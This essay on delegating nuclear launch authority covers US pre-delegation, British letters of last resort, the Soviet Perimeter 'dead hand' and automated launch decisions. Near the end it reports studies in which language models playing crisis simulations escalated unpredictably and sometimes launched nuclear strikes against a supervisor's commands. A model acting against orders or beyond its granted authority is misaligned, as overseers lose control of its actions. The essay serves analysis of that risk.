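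Feaver and Geers also thought that devolution in practice would soon depart from the legal order of succession, and Johnson's White House provides an example. Burr describes notes from a briefing on Furtherance in March 1964, when the country had no vice president. In the notes, the power passed from the president to Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, although the speaker of the House came before him by law.

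Pre-delegation avoids the search for a successor because the president gives the order while he is still alive. Feaver and Geers argue that this makes a commander's action lawful, since the instructions stand in for the order the president would have given. The president can also make the permission as broad or narrow as he likes and take back control when communications return. Pre-delegation costs almost nothing, while building communications that could survive every conceivable attack would be ruinously expensive.

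Orders given in advance also require political leaders to understand what they have authorized. Otherwise the leaders' idea of the policy and the officers' idea of it will come to differ. Eisenhower wrote parts of his instructions himself and asked Thomas Gates, the deputy defense secretary, to brief the commanders so that all would be "of one mind as to the letter and the spirit." Johnson was less involved in his. He approved the 1964 version as basically the same as Eisenhower's, and his advisers did not tell him about the flaw that Rostow called dangerous until four and a half years later.

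The main objection is that a commander equipped to give a valid order without Washington can also make an unauthorized one look authorized. Blair's account makes this a practical concern. He wrote in 1993 that, despite the common belief about presidential codes, the American and Russian militaries both held all the codes needed to order an all-out attack.

Some of these officers might not have kept to their instructions. Feaver and Geers recount that in 1957 General Curtis LeMay of SAC told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviets massing aircraft for an attack, he would strike before they left the ground. The instructions Eisenhower later approved allowed retaliation only after an attack had occurred. LeMay may have been boasting, but a general who thought as he did, and who had the means to give a convincing order, could have started a war that the president would have tried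 to avoid.

The conditions are also hard to write, because strict ones may not fit what happens and loose ones leave too much to interpretation. Feaver and Geers think the case for orders given in advance is strongest for air-defense weapons, which have only a short time to work and would mostly explode over American and Canadian territory, so mistaken use would be less likely to provoke the enemy. They also expect trouble returning authority to the president in a fast-moving crisis.

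That last point weakens their claim that pre-delegation is revocable. In peacetime a president can rewrite or cancel the instructions, as Johnson did. But the permission takes effect only when he can't reach the commander, so he can't cancel it then. If communications return after a launch, a bomber crew might hear that the president is alive and turn around, but a missile can't be recalled. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told that commander to warn crewed forces sent to retaliate that they might be recalled before they reached their targets.

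### The letter in the safe

Britain's letters of last resort, the sealed notes in its submarines' safes, put the decision closer to the weapon, with a captain whose crew can already launch. Normally someone destroys the letter, presumably unread, at the end of a tour. Feaver and Geers mention the letters as a solution to the problem of how much to make public. Deterrence works better if the enemy knows that retaliation doesn't depend on the government's survival, but an enemy who knew the exact conditions might find a way around them. Britain makes the letters' existence public and keeps their contents secret, whereas the United States hid both the existence and the contents of its own advance orders for decades.

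A prime minister could use the letter to order retaliation, forbid it, or leave the choice to the captain. If the letter forbids retaliation and the captain obeys, he has received no power over nuclear use, even though he has the physical means, because the prime minister has already made the decision. The captain still has to judge whether the government is gone, which no prime minister can determine in advance. The letter doesn't physically lock or unlock anything, so its authority depends entirely on the crew treating it as an order.

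### Perimeter, step by step

Soviet leaders had a fear similar to the Americans'. Hoffman writes in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race* that from Leonid Brezhnev's time onward they feared "decapitation," meaning that American missiles could kill them within minutes. In an interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), the missile engineer Viktor Surikov said that the Soviet leaders who really knew the system, including its communications, launchers and missiles, did not believe it could ride out an attack and respond effectively. He said this was the main reason the Soviet posture favored striking first.

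Perimeter was meant to make waiting possible. What outsiders know about it comes mostly from people who worked on it. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, interviewed Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed key details for him. Another important witness was Colonel Valery Yarynich, whose assignment was to perfect the system, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). He later described it to the journalist Nicholas Thompson. Combining Blair's account with Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, gives roughly this sequence:

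1. The system lies mostly dormant until senior officials switch it on in a crisis. In Blair's account the General Staff, the highest military body, does this by sending a message to a special radio station near Moscow. The message contains part of the unlock codes that the General Staff otherwise keeps from lower levels.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors begin looking for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
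3. If the sensors find such signs, the system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work.
4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal layers of command.
5. After the duty team has done its part, the station transmits a launch order, complete with unlock codes, through a buried low-frequency antenna to sites as far as 600 miles away.
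6. Command rockets at those sites record the order and launch themselves. During a flight of about 30 minutes they broadcast it to the missile fields below, and the nuclear missiles fire without any action by their local crews.

An attack might destroy the cables, antennas and relay stations between Moscow and the missile fields, but a rocket carrying a radio transmitter can reach many silos directly from high above them. Blair describes such command rockets hidden in ordinary missile silos and on mobile launchers. The receiving missiles had to be able to launch by remote command, which also gave Moscow tighter control over its forces in normal times.

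The best-documented trial took place on November 13, 1984. American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart, which at first seemed unremarkable. Blair's sources explained that the General Staff had activated the system from a simulated war room in Leningrad. The radio station then sent an order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to an SS-18 intercontinental missile, which left its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. The trial is strong evidence that the rockets could pass on an order and launch a distant missile. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen in the bunker, because the General Staff was intact and no nuclear explosion had set off the sensors.

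### How automatic was the "dead hand"?

Surikov told Hines in September 1993 that he and his staff had designed an automatic trigger for Perimeter, in which seismic, light and radiation sensors would launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. The director of his institute and the Communist Party secretary for military industry both approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of another general, Varfolomei Korobushin, and the trigger, Surikov said, "was never realized." Perimeter's common nickname, the Dead Hand, has nonetheless encouraged a belief that computers alone would decide to launch.

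Other accounts also describe Perimeter as less than fully automatic. West Hawaii Today calls the system that entered service in 1985 "partially automatic." Daily Kos (2009) quotes an account in which the Soviets drew up plans for full automation, decided it was too risky to entrust the decision to computers, and built a "human firewall" of officers in a bunker. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, summarizing Thompson, reports that the machine wasn't totally automatic.

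Hines, however, worked from notes of his conversation with Surikov and had no recording. He also remarks that Korobushin, the general who supposedly had the design stopped, had told him months earlier that the system existed. The two men may have meant different things by "the system." Command rockets with a human crew could have gone into service after Akhromeev turned down the automatic trigger, which would make both statements true. This seems the most likely reading, but it depends on memories and labels that nobody has fully reconciled.

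Blair's article is partly responsible for the more extreme picture. He called Perimeter a "doomsday machine" and described it as launching warheads automatically, but also wrote that a small team had to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures," with everything else automated. RAND, the research organization, describes the Dead Hand as an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. That could be true of a system with a duty officer, who is not a national leader, but a reader could easily take it to mean that no human is involved.

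Blair and Thompson disagree about how many people are in the bunker and, more importantly, about whether those people have authority over the launch. Blair describes a team that carries out mechanical procedures, which suggests technicians finishing a job. In Thompson's account, the person on duty receives launch authority, and with it the power to destroy much of the world. An officer turning a key could fit either description. To tell which is right, one would need to see his orders and know what his superiors had trained him to do if he had doubts.

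Yarynich and another Soviet insider, Zheleznyakov, also told Thompson that Perimeter was meant to restrain their own side, which differs from the usual account of its purpose. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that the missiles would be launched even if he died. Without it, he might feel that he had to launch at once or lose the chance. This would explain why the Soviets kept Perimeter secret, since it could calm their generals without the enemy knowing about it, as a deterrent would require.

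The argument makes sense, and Surikov's remarks about leaders who doubted their forces could survive an attack suggest that those leaders had fears to calm. But the argument comes from people who helped build the system and had reason to think well of it. No published case shows a Soviet leader holding back because of Perimeter.

### Who could still refuse

Pre-delegation and Perimeter divide the work between people and prior instructions in nearly opposite ways. Under the original Furtherance orders, an American commander had to judge the facts, including whether an attack had happened and whether the president was out of reach, and the orders then fixed the response. In Perimeter, equipment assesses the facts and the duty crew handles the response. The crew might be able to refuse, but it would have trouble finding out whether it should, because it becomes involved only after the lines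 to the General Staff have gone dead and would presumably have little independent knowledge of the situation.

It is uncertain whether the team could have refused to launch. An officer who had received launch authority, as Thompson describes, could presumably have held back without disobeying anyone. If the orders were instead to carry out the mechanical procedures Blair describes, holding back would have meant disobeying them, although the launch might still have stalled if the team had done nothing.

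The other arrangements leave more people able to refuse. An American general who decided to retaliate would still have needed bomber crews to fly and missile crews to turn their keys. If he was acting without authority, they could stop him only by doubting an order that looked genuine. A British captain also needs his crew, who live together and can ask each other questions. Perimeter bypasses the crews at the missile fields. If the system worked as Blair described, an officer at a silo in Kazakhstan who thought the order was insane could not have stopped the launch.

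One advantage of Perimeter's bypassing officers in the field is that they can't launch on their own initiative. Nor can the crew in the radio bunker on an ordinary day, because it lacks part of the codes until the General Staff sends its message. An American commander with pre-delegated authority had to have his codes ready in peacetime, and a British crew can fire from the start of its patrol. In Arceneaux's terms, Perimeter looks like conditional control, because it hands over the ability to launch only once a crisis has begun. It is the best of the three at preventing a rogue officer in the field from starting a war in peacetime.

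Perimeter offers less protection against the people at the top of the armed forces. Blair says the General Staff would activate it, while Thompson refers more vaguely to a high official. Neither establishes that a political leader had to agree. If the generals could activate it alone, Soviet control was highly centralized but not civilian. Eisenhower's system spread the ability to launch more widely, but a civilian decided who would have it and argued over the wording of the orders.

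Revoking each kind of advance order also requires a working connection. A president who reaches his commander can withdraw the permission. A prime minister can send new orders to a submarine that is still receiving. With Perimeter, a live line to the General Staff keeps authority from passing to the bunker. A broken line is therefore a reason to act, and it also prevents anyone from correcting an error. A commander who lost contact could try another radio, wait for a messenger or notice that a nearby city was still broadcasting, but equipment could do these things only if its designers had thought of them.

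The Dead Hand is most dangerous when it is switched on. Explosions or other shocks could mislead its sensors, and communications are especially likely to fail for unrelated reasons during a crisis. RAND treats a false indication of attack in the Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war, alongside a false alarm in early warning and the escalation of a conventional conflict. Blair thought the chance of an accidental launch could not be known but was clearly higher in a crisis. The duty crew is the last safeguard against such an error, and its ability to stop one depends heavily on what its members can see and how long they have.

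### From pre-delegated to automated authority

Feaver and Geers studied nuclear pre-delegation to ask whether cyber commanders should have something like it. They found that nuclear and cyber attacks both come fast, can surprise the defender, and involve technology that few political leaders understand. But it is often hard to tell who is behind a cyberattack, whereas a ballistic missile can be traced to its launch site. Even a severe cyberattack would also do far less damage than a nuclear war, so leaders have less reason to accept the risks of pre-delegation.

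Under most scenarios, a nuclear commander would have enough warning to think about his response, but a cyberattack may do all its damage before a commander has gathered any evidence. Feaver and Geers therefore suggest that the cyber counterpart of nuclear pre-delegation might be "the automated authority to respond." They point out that fear of an automatic response had been one of the main objections to nuclear pre-delegation, yet they consider some automation inevitable in cyber defense.

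They thought leaders could easily grant this authority for defensive actions, such as blocking malicious traffic, because system administrators already have the right to protect their networks and a program just does it sooner. But they thought a counterattack would need so much human planning that there would be time to ask permission. That judgment was based on the tools of 2017, and it gets weaker as machines do more of the planning.

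Surprise, unlike speed, makes it hard to write specific orders in advance. Antivirus companies were collecting more than 100,000 unique samples of malicious code a day, too many for anyone to write a separate instruction for each. Feaver and Geers concluded that cyber permissions might have to be looser than nuclear ones and cover broad categories of attack. A loose permission requires a human commander to use more judgment, but it lets a program act in many situations that no person has considered individually, before or during the attack.

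For a network filter, moving from pre-delegated to automated authority looks like a change of degree. If the filter blocks a harmless connection, an administrator can usually restore it, and the owner can adjust the rule the same day. Feaver and Geers said that cyber defense doesn't pose the always/never dilemma as nuclear weapons do. Their comfort with automated blocking therefore does little to support automated retaliation, even though later advocates of an American dead hand also cite the shortage of time.

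One could still argue that the nuclear case is a matter of degree too. Suppose a president tells a completely obedient officer to launch if three conditions hold, and an engineer programs a computer with the same three conditions. The officer and the computer would act identically in every situation the president foresaw. Unlike LeMay, the computer would also have no ideas of its own about when a war should begin. If the worry about pre-delegation is that an officer may depart from his instructions, a machine that can't depart from them looks like an improvement.

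An order to a commander differs in kind from an automatic trigger because someone can still hold back the attack in a situation the president did not foresee. Eisenhower wanted his commanders to understand the spirit of their instructions because he knew the wording would not cover everything. An officer who confirmed all three conditions might still realize that the explosions were an accident, or that the president would never have wanted an attack in these circumstances. The officer could then hold back, even if the order was badly worded. Surikov's automatic trigger would have left no one between the sensors and the command rockets who could do so.

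Perimeter with a duty crew is harder to classify, because the crew may have been present without having a decision to make. They had one if they could listen for civilian radio stations, try other lines to Moscow and wait without disobeying orders. But their role in the launch was much closer to that of the equipment if they had only the system's own signal, a few minutes and a checklist.

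## The argument that automation delegates to the machine

If the Soviet Union had installed Surikov's automatic trigger, many writers would say its leaders had delegated the launch decision to a machine. In *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, James Johnson writes of "pre-delegating military force" to machines and treats "automating escalation" as a synonym. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in *Delegating war initiation to machines* (2024) that using autonomous systems to initiate force "may effectively constitute a delegation" of the decision to start a war.

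Neither writer sets the argument out step by step, but it runs roughly like this:

1. To delegate a decision is to let another settle it.
2. An automated launch system settles, when the moment comes, whether a weapon fires.
3. No person's choice comes between the system's input and the launch.
4. So whoever puts the system into service delegates the decision to it.

If the argument is sound, an automatic launcher belongs at the delegative end of Feaver's spectrum, and the worries about Eisenhower's commanders apply to it too. James Johnson himself thinks commanders are unlikely to knowingly hand launch authority to a machine, and he is more concerned about decision aids that gradually replace their own thinking. But a machine that fires by itself is the better test of the argument, because nobody disputes that it acts last.

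### What a delegate has that a coin lacks

Suppose a president who can't make up her mind agrees to abide by a coin toss. The toss settles the matter, and no person's choice intervenes once the coin is in the air. Yet nobody would say she had delegated the decision to the coin. Letting something settle a question is therefore not enough to delegate it, so "another" in the opening step has to mean more than "something else."

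Unlike a coin, Eisenhower's commanders held authority, knew what the president was trying to achieve, could refuse to act, and could be court-martialed for abusing their position. Some of these features are not necessary for delegation. The instructions were for a day when the president might be dead and the courts gone, and the commanders would still have been his delegates. A general too obedient ever to refuse would also have been a delegate, as long as his orders left him something to decide.

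Authority is harder to do without. Authority in the sense of permission only makes sense for someone who could do wrong by acting without it. A general who launches without permission commits a crime, but a launcher that fires at the wrong time has either malfunctioned or worked properly on a bad instruction, and investigators will look for the person who built it, set it or tampered with it. A computer program's "permissions" are limits on what it is able to do. A machine wired to a missile is able to launch it, but it is doubtful that the machine can have the authority to do so.

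James Johnson puts most weight on understanding. He draws on the military idea of mission command, in which a commander relies on subordinates to carry out the spirit of his intentions when information is incomplete and the situation has changed. He doubts that machines can do this, partly because they would have to recognize when an adversary is signaling restraint. Since he wrote, language models have become able to restate an order's purpose and apply it to new situations. Whether or not this counts as understanding, a leader would mainly want to know whether the output serves her purpose in cases that her wording missed.

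A defender of the argument can drop the requirements that a delegate hold authority and be open to punishment, and the version worth testing uses this less demanding idea of a delegate. On this view, a leader delegates when she leaves a question open and something else answers it in response to the facts of the case. An officer meets this condition, but the coin does not, because the way it lands has nothing to do with the facts. A machine that met the condition could not be guilty of anything, but the leader would still have given up her say over what happens in that case, just as she does with an officer.

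### Working, shirking and software

Feaver's later book, *Armed Servants* (2003), offers a theory of what civilians risk when they delegate to soldiers. He adapted the theory from economics, where a "principal" hires an "agent" to do work that the principal can't do or can't fully observe. In his version, civilian leaders are the principals and the armed forces are the agents. Officers know more about their own work than the civilians do, and they may want different things.

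Feaver says officers are "working" when they do what civilians want in the way civilians want it, and "shirking" when they don't. Shirking has little to do with laziness. An officer who exaggerates the cost of an operation he dislikes is shirking, and so is one who labors day and night to fight a war his own way.

In the model, civilians choose how closely to monitor, officers choose whether to work or shirk, and civilians who discover shirking choose whether to punish it. In a simplified version, let *g* be what an officer gains by doing things his way, *p* the chance that civilians find out and punish him, and *c* what he would lose if punished. He works if *p* × *c* is greater than *g*. If *g* is 2 and *c* is 10, the chance of punishment has to exceed 20 percent. Civilians can raise *p* with inspections and audits, raise *c* with harsher penalties, or lower *g* by promoting officers who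 already share their preferences.

Nuclear pre-delegation is a hard case for this theory even with human agents. When LeMay talked of striking first, he was in effect announcing that he would shirk. The prospect of punishment after a nuclear war would hardly have deterred him, since both *p* and *c* would have been close to zero. Eisenhower had to rely on choosing the right commanders and making sure they understood him.

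The gap between what the principal wants and what the agent does remains when the agent is software, but its cause is different. An officer may depart from the leader's wishes because of his career or his loyalty to the Air Force, while a classifier's output departs from them because its training data or training objective did not capture them. The leader is still at an informational disadvantage, perhaps a worse one, since an officer can at least explain himself under questioning.

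Delegating to a machine instead of a general partly improves monitoring. Engineers can run a model through a million simulated attacks and then run an identical copy through a million more, which they could not do with a person, but they can test only the situations they think of.

The theory fails on punishment, because nothing that happens to a classifier is bad for it, so no penalty can deter it. Developers penalize wrong outputs during training, but those penalties adjust the model and don't deter the finished product. Mentioning shutdown in a language model's instructions might change its answers, since any text in the instructions can, but designers would have to test whether this made the model more obedient. Feaver's account of how delegation goes wrong therefore applies to software far better than his account of how to keep it in check. Selection and clear instructions, the tools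 Eisenhower relied on, still have equivalents in testing and specification.

### A timer, a rule, a classifier and an agent

Another objection to the claim that the machine settles whether to launch is that a machine following a fixed rule only carries out the choice of whoever wrote the rule, so that person has already settled it. The strength of this objection depends on the machine. For example, a leader who fears losing contact with her forces might be able to connect any one of four devices to the same missiles.

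The simplest automated system is a timer that fires at noon unless the leader cancels it. She makes the decision when she sets it, and the timer only adds a delay. If she dies at eleven, nobody can change her mind for her, but the timer still isn't a delegate. A will also takes effect after its author's death without deciding anything itself, though its executor may have decisions to make.

Next is a sensor rule, like the launcher that fires after nuclear explosions and an hour's silence from the capital. Unlike the coin, it responds to facts the leader doesn't know in advance. But the rule already specifies a response to every combination of readings, so she has left no decision open.

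One could reply that a rule may apply in cases its author never imagined. An earthquake, a fire at a nuclear plant and a cut cable might together trigger the launcher. The author chose to launch in that case only in the sense that someone who signs a contract unread agrees to its clauses. But a colleague could have read the rule beforehand, worked out what it would do after such an earthquake, and warned the author. Lay did this with the draft instructions for Eisenhower's commanders. The mistake is the author's, and someone can find it by reading the rule. This is less true of larger programs. A system with thousands of interacting rules may be unreadable in practice, so there is no clear line between fixed rules and learned models.

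The third device is a trained classifier. Developers train it on sensor records labeled "attack" or "no attack," and it fires when its score for "attack" passes 0.95. Someone chooses that threshold, but the boundary between the two categories emerges from training and isn't written down by anyone. James Johnson points out that a nuclear warning system would have to be trained almost entirely on simulated data, because real data on nuclear attacks is scarce. Any real attack would therefore differ from the training examples, perhaps in ways that matter. The classifier's output would then be one that nobody had chosen or could have predicted by reading the model.

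A critic might answer that a frozen classifier is a fixed rule too. It can give the same output for the same input every time, so whoever approved the classifier approved all of its outputs. But approving a classifier without knowing what those outputs will be is a lot like appointing an officer after reading his file. The leader chooses the officer but doesn't make his later judgments for him. The reply to the objection therefore succeeds here, and "delegate" in the thin sense begins to fit, but only for the question of whether an attack is under way. The leader has already decided what happens if the answer is yes. She would be in much the same position if she had wired the missiles to the report of a human warning officer.

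The last case is an agent built on a language model. The leader gives it access to message traffic and the launch system, with written instructions to deter attacks, retaliate in proportion if one occurs, and avoid needless escalation. The agent's output then determines what counts as proportionate, which targets to hit, and whether to wait for better information. President Johnson's advisers left roughly these questions to commanders when they revised the Furtherance orders in 1968. The agent lacks an officer's authority and cannot be punished, but it has most of the other features that make an officer a delegate.

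The argument is therefore too broad. It fails for the timer and, at least where people can read the rule, for the sensor rule. It does show that a leader who uses the classifier has delegated a finding of fact, and that a leader who uses the agent has delegated a decision about what to do.

### Language models in the leader's chair

Several research groups have put language models in charge of simulated crises, which gives some idea of how the agent might behave. In an early test, Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran five models through a simulated 14-day crisis, with 27 preset actions to choose from, ranging from negotiation to war. As summarized in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), every model escalated at first, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in when this happened.

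The most elaborate recent study is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games lasting 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The actions came from a 30-step ladder from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time.

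Every game involved nuclear threats or posturing. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games, but this probably overstates how often models fired nuclear weapons. His ladder ranks a threat of strategic attack above limited nuclear strikes, so a model that made the threat without first launching a strike apparently counts as having used tactical weapons. All-out nuclear war happened three times. No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when it was losing.

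GPT-5.2 showed the clearest example of unforeseen behavior. It was restrained and lost every game without a deadline, but it won 75 percent of games with one, and its median peak of escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 1,000 is all-out war. In one game it mostly held back for 18 turns, then on the nineteenth ordered a campaign of nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater." The simulation sometimes raised a player's action at random to imitate accidents, and it raised these strikes to all-out war. Payne attributes both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars to such accidents in his main text, although in three footnotes he still describes the model as choosing them.

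An official who had seen only the games without deadlines would have thought GPT-5.2 was a cautious choice. No engineer had written a rule that it should strike as time ran out, and no player or researcher selected the strike. This is quite strong evidence that a language model can settle a question in a way no person chose.

Payne's games are weaker evidence about how these models would behave with real weapons. Under the rules, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a big enough lead ended the game, so escalating was often good play. Payne also wrote the leaders' personalities, and one of them was "unpredictable," so when Gemini produced reasoning about the value of unpredictability, it was partly following its instructions. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, which makes it hard to separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. The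 sample was also small, at 21 games.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave up realism for scale in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising. Eight models answered each version five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

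Nuclear use made up under 2 percent of each model's escalation responses, while nuclear threats made up 8 to 22 percent. A model's five runs all gave the same answer for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, some runs recommended a nuclear option and others a non-nuclear one. That share was 42 percent for DeepSeek, the least consistent model.

This inconsistency supports the argument in one way, by confirming that nobody had fixed the answer in advance. But an answer that changes when the question stays the same looks more like the coin than like an officer's judgment. Some of the variation comes from the test itself, because Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options and ran the models at a setting that deliberately lets outputs vary. Other variation depended on the facts, which is closer to discretion, whether or not it is good discretion. Models chose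 nuclear options in 31 percent of responses when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, and a quarter of the responses for China that the researchers reviewed by hand cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

Touchent found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese than in English. A leader choosing a human delegate would not expect the delegate's willingness to use nuclear weapons to depend on which language he was thinking in.

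None of this shows that an officer would do better. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and experts might disagree with one another just as much. They cite a study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, but the simulation included no nuclear options.

These experiments also do not match the argument closely. Payne's models played heads of state, and those of Jensen and colleagues advised heads of state. Neither study tested whether a model given limited authority would stay within its limits, which is what a leader would most want to know about a delegate. Xu and colleagues (2025) came closer. According to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, they tested 12 models in simulated settings and found that the models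 sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. Stronger reasoning ability did not remove the problem. In an officer, this would be shirking of the worst kind. The experiment shows that a language model can act against orders, but not how often a system built and tested for military use would do so.

### Whom a president may delegate to

Section 301 of title 3 of the US Code lets the president delegate legal functions to the head of an executive department or agency, or to an official whose appointment requires the Senate's consent. It does not provide for delegation to a computer program. The president must make the delegation in writing, publish it in the *Federal Register*, and remain responsible for what the official does. The president can revoke the delegation at any time.

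But Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders don't fit section 301 either. Generals and admirals do need the Senate's consent, as the section requires, but it also requires publication in the *Federal Register*, and the instructions were secret. Their legal basis has to lie elsewhere. The next section of the U.S. Code, *Scope of delegation of functions* (2024), allows for one by providing that the chapter does not limit any "existing or inherent right" of the president to delegate.

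Executive branch lawyers have long claimed such a right. In *Can Congress Bar Fully Autonomous Nuclear Command and Control?*, Deeks and Waxman (2023) trace the claim to 1860, when the attorney general told President Buchanan that he could decide "what officer shall perform any particular duty." In a 1981 opinion, the Justice Department said that the president could not delegate the ultimate responsibilities of commander in chief, but could make arrangements with "civilian and military subordinates" so that the chain of command would work quickly in an emergency. In 1996 the department again insisted that the president alone could choose personnel for military command.

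These opinions all concern people, but Deeks and Waxman expect that executive branch lawyers would stretch them to cover machines, reasoning that if the president may choose who performs a military function, he may choose a machine. They were writing about a bill by Senator Edward Markey and three colleagues to ban federal spending on the use of autonomous systems to launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. According to the 1981 opinion, Congress can forbid a president to delegate a power that comes from a statute. A president who relied on his constitutional power to defend the country would have a stronger case for ignoring the ban. The bill's supporters could reply that it protects the president's command by keeping a machine from deciding in his place.

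Both sides of that dispute treat the machine as a delegate. Deeks and Waxman suggest that Congress would probably be on firmer ground if it banned spending on developing such a system, because Congress decides which weapons the armed forces have. Classifying an automatic launcher as a weapon therefore helps Congress, while classifying it as a subordinate helps the president, who has wide freedom to choose subordinates. Deeks and Waxman doubt that the two branches would ever clearly resolve the matter.

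The law of delegation must also address who answers for the result. *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers*, a law review article, lists the problems with letting others exercise the president's powers. The agent may not act as the president intended, political accountability becomes diffuse, and control passes from civilians to the military when the agent ranks below the secretary of defense. A machine could cause the first two problems, but it is neither civilian nor military. In UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, Deeks adds that delegation can obscure who made a decision. If one of Eisenhower's seven commanders had used his authority, Congress, if it survived, could have called him to testify. After a launch by a classifier, Congress would have to call the official who approved the software and the engineers who trained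 it, and perhaps none of them could explain why the score had passed 0.95.

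## The argument that automation delegates to those who configure it

Congress would want to question that official and those engineers because they made the choices behind the score. On another view of automation, the leader has delegated to them, not to the machine.

The people who configure an automated system select the data it learns from, set the threshold at which it raises an alarm, draw up the options it can offer, and write the conditions under which it acts. They may be officers, war planners, officials or contractors. A head of government rarely makes any of these choices and may not understand them well enough to object to one. Yet in a crisis, these choices largely determine what she hears and what she can order. On this argument, the power she appears to hold has passed to the configurers, perhaps years before the crisis.

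Feaver describes delegation as a bequeathal of de facto power, which only partly fits the case of those who configure automation. Their power is de facto, but a leader can hardly bequeath something she doesn't know she has. Eisenhower knew who his delegates were and argued over their instructions. Even Feaver's theory of how civilians monitor soldiers assumes that the civilians know they have an agent. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective influence over the decision, and these terms fit the case better. Automation could leave all the formal authority with the leader while much of the real authority moves elsewhere, without anyone breaking a rule or wanting power.

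The argument that automation delegates to those who configure it is most convincing when the machine itself is hard to regard as a delegate. If an engineer chose to have an automatic launcher fire after an hour without word from the government, that engineer decided how long the country waits before it launches.

### Choices made before the alarm

The first choice is which data to use. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that engineers have records of what a ballistic missile launch looks like to a sensor, but for newer or little-tested missiles they may have to add simulated data from physical models of burning rocket fuel. There is very little data on failures of the warning system itself, so engineers would have to construct it. Whoever writes the simulation therefore decides what an attack and a malfunction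 look like to the model. If they simulate only large salvos, the model may do badly with a single missile fired by mistake.

Other configuration choices concern the options. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect AI to enter American nuclear command mainly in warning and decision support, with a smaller role in "adaptive targeting," where software updates and reorders the target list as new intelligence arrives. Someone has to specify for that software what makes one target more important than another. Someone also has to write the conditions for acting. Eisenhower's drafters widened the commanders' authority by giving a single submerged submarine entering a major port as an example of a major assault.

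Some people who configure nuclear command systems may not know they are doing so. Saltini and colleagues stress that many of these systems also serve conventional forces. An officer who adjusts a shared sensor for a conventional war may also change what a president would hear about a nuclear attack.

### A threshold, worked through

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a country's sensors issue an alert for anything that might be a missile attack, and one alert in 100,000 is a real attack. A classifier examines every alert and flags the ones it scores as attacks. Its engineers can choose between two settings. Setting A catches 99.9 percent of real attacks and flags one in 1,000 false alerts. Setting B catches 95 percent of real attacks and flags one in 1,000,000 false alerts.

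Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged alert is a real attack. Let *p* be the share of alerts that are real attacks, *s* the share of real attacks the classifier flags, and *f* the share of false alerts it flags. Then:

P(attack, given a flag) = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

For setting A, this is 0.00000999 / (0.00000999 + 0.00099999), or about 1 percent. For setting B, it is 0.0000095 / (0.0000095 + 0.000001), or about 90 percent. The same result is easier to see with 100 million alerts, which would include 1,000 real attacks, an unrealistically high number used only to avoid fractions.

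| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks flagged | 999 | 950 |
| Real attacks missed | 1 | 50 |
| False alerts flagged | about 100,000 | about 100 |
| Chance that a flag is a real attack | about 1% | about 90% |

Under A, the classifier catches almost every attack, but 99 in 100 flags are false. A president who heard that the system was "99.9 percent accurate" might be nearly certain that a flag meant an attack. Under B, she could take a flag very seriously, but the classifier would miss one attack in twenty.

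Whoever chooses the setting also chooses the balance between always and never. In the table, moving from A to B means missing 49 more attacks and avoiding about 99,900 false flags, so B is better only if a missed attack does less harm than roughly 2,000 false flags. Engineers can calculate that ratio, but their training doesn't prepare them to judge whether a missed attack is worse than 2,000 false flags. That judgment depends on how much risk of accidental war a country should accept for the sake of a reliable deterrent.

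The answer also depends on what a flag triggers. If it only prompts warning officers to check the radar, A may be sensible, because people will reject most of the false flags. If it launches missiles, A would be catastrophic. An official who connects the classifier to something new can therefore change the balance of risks without changing the setting. The Defense Innovation Unit's call for warning software whose alerts could feed "automated workflows" would allow this kind of change.

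Someone also has to choose the figure of one in 100,000, because no country has a record of nuclear missile attacks from which to estimate it. If only one alert in ten million were a real attack, a flag under B would mean about a 9 percent chance of attack instead of 90. In a severe crisis, when perhaps one alert in 100 is real, a flag under A would mean about a 91 percent chance. Any probability shown on the officer's screen depends on one of these assumed rates, and the officer may not know which.

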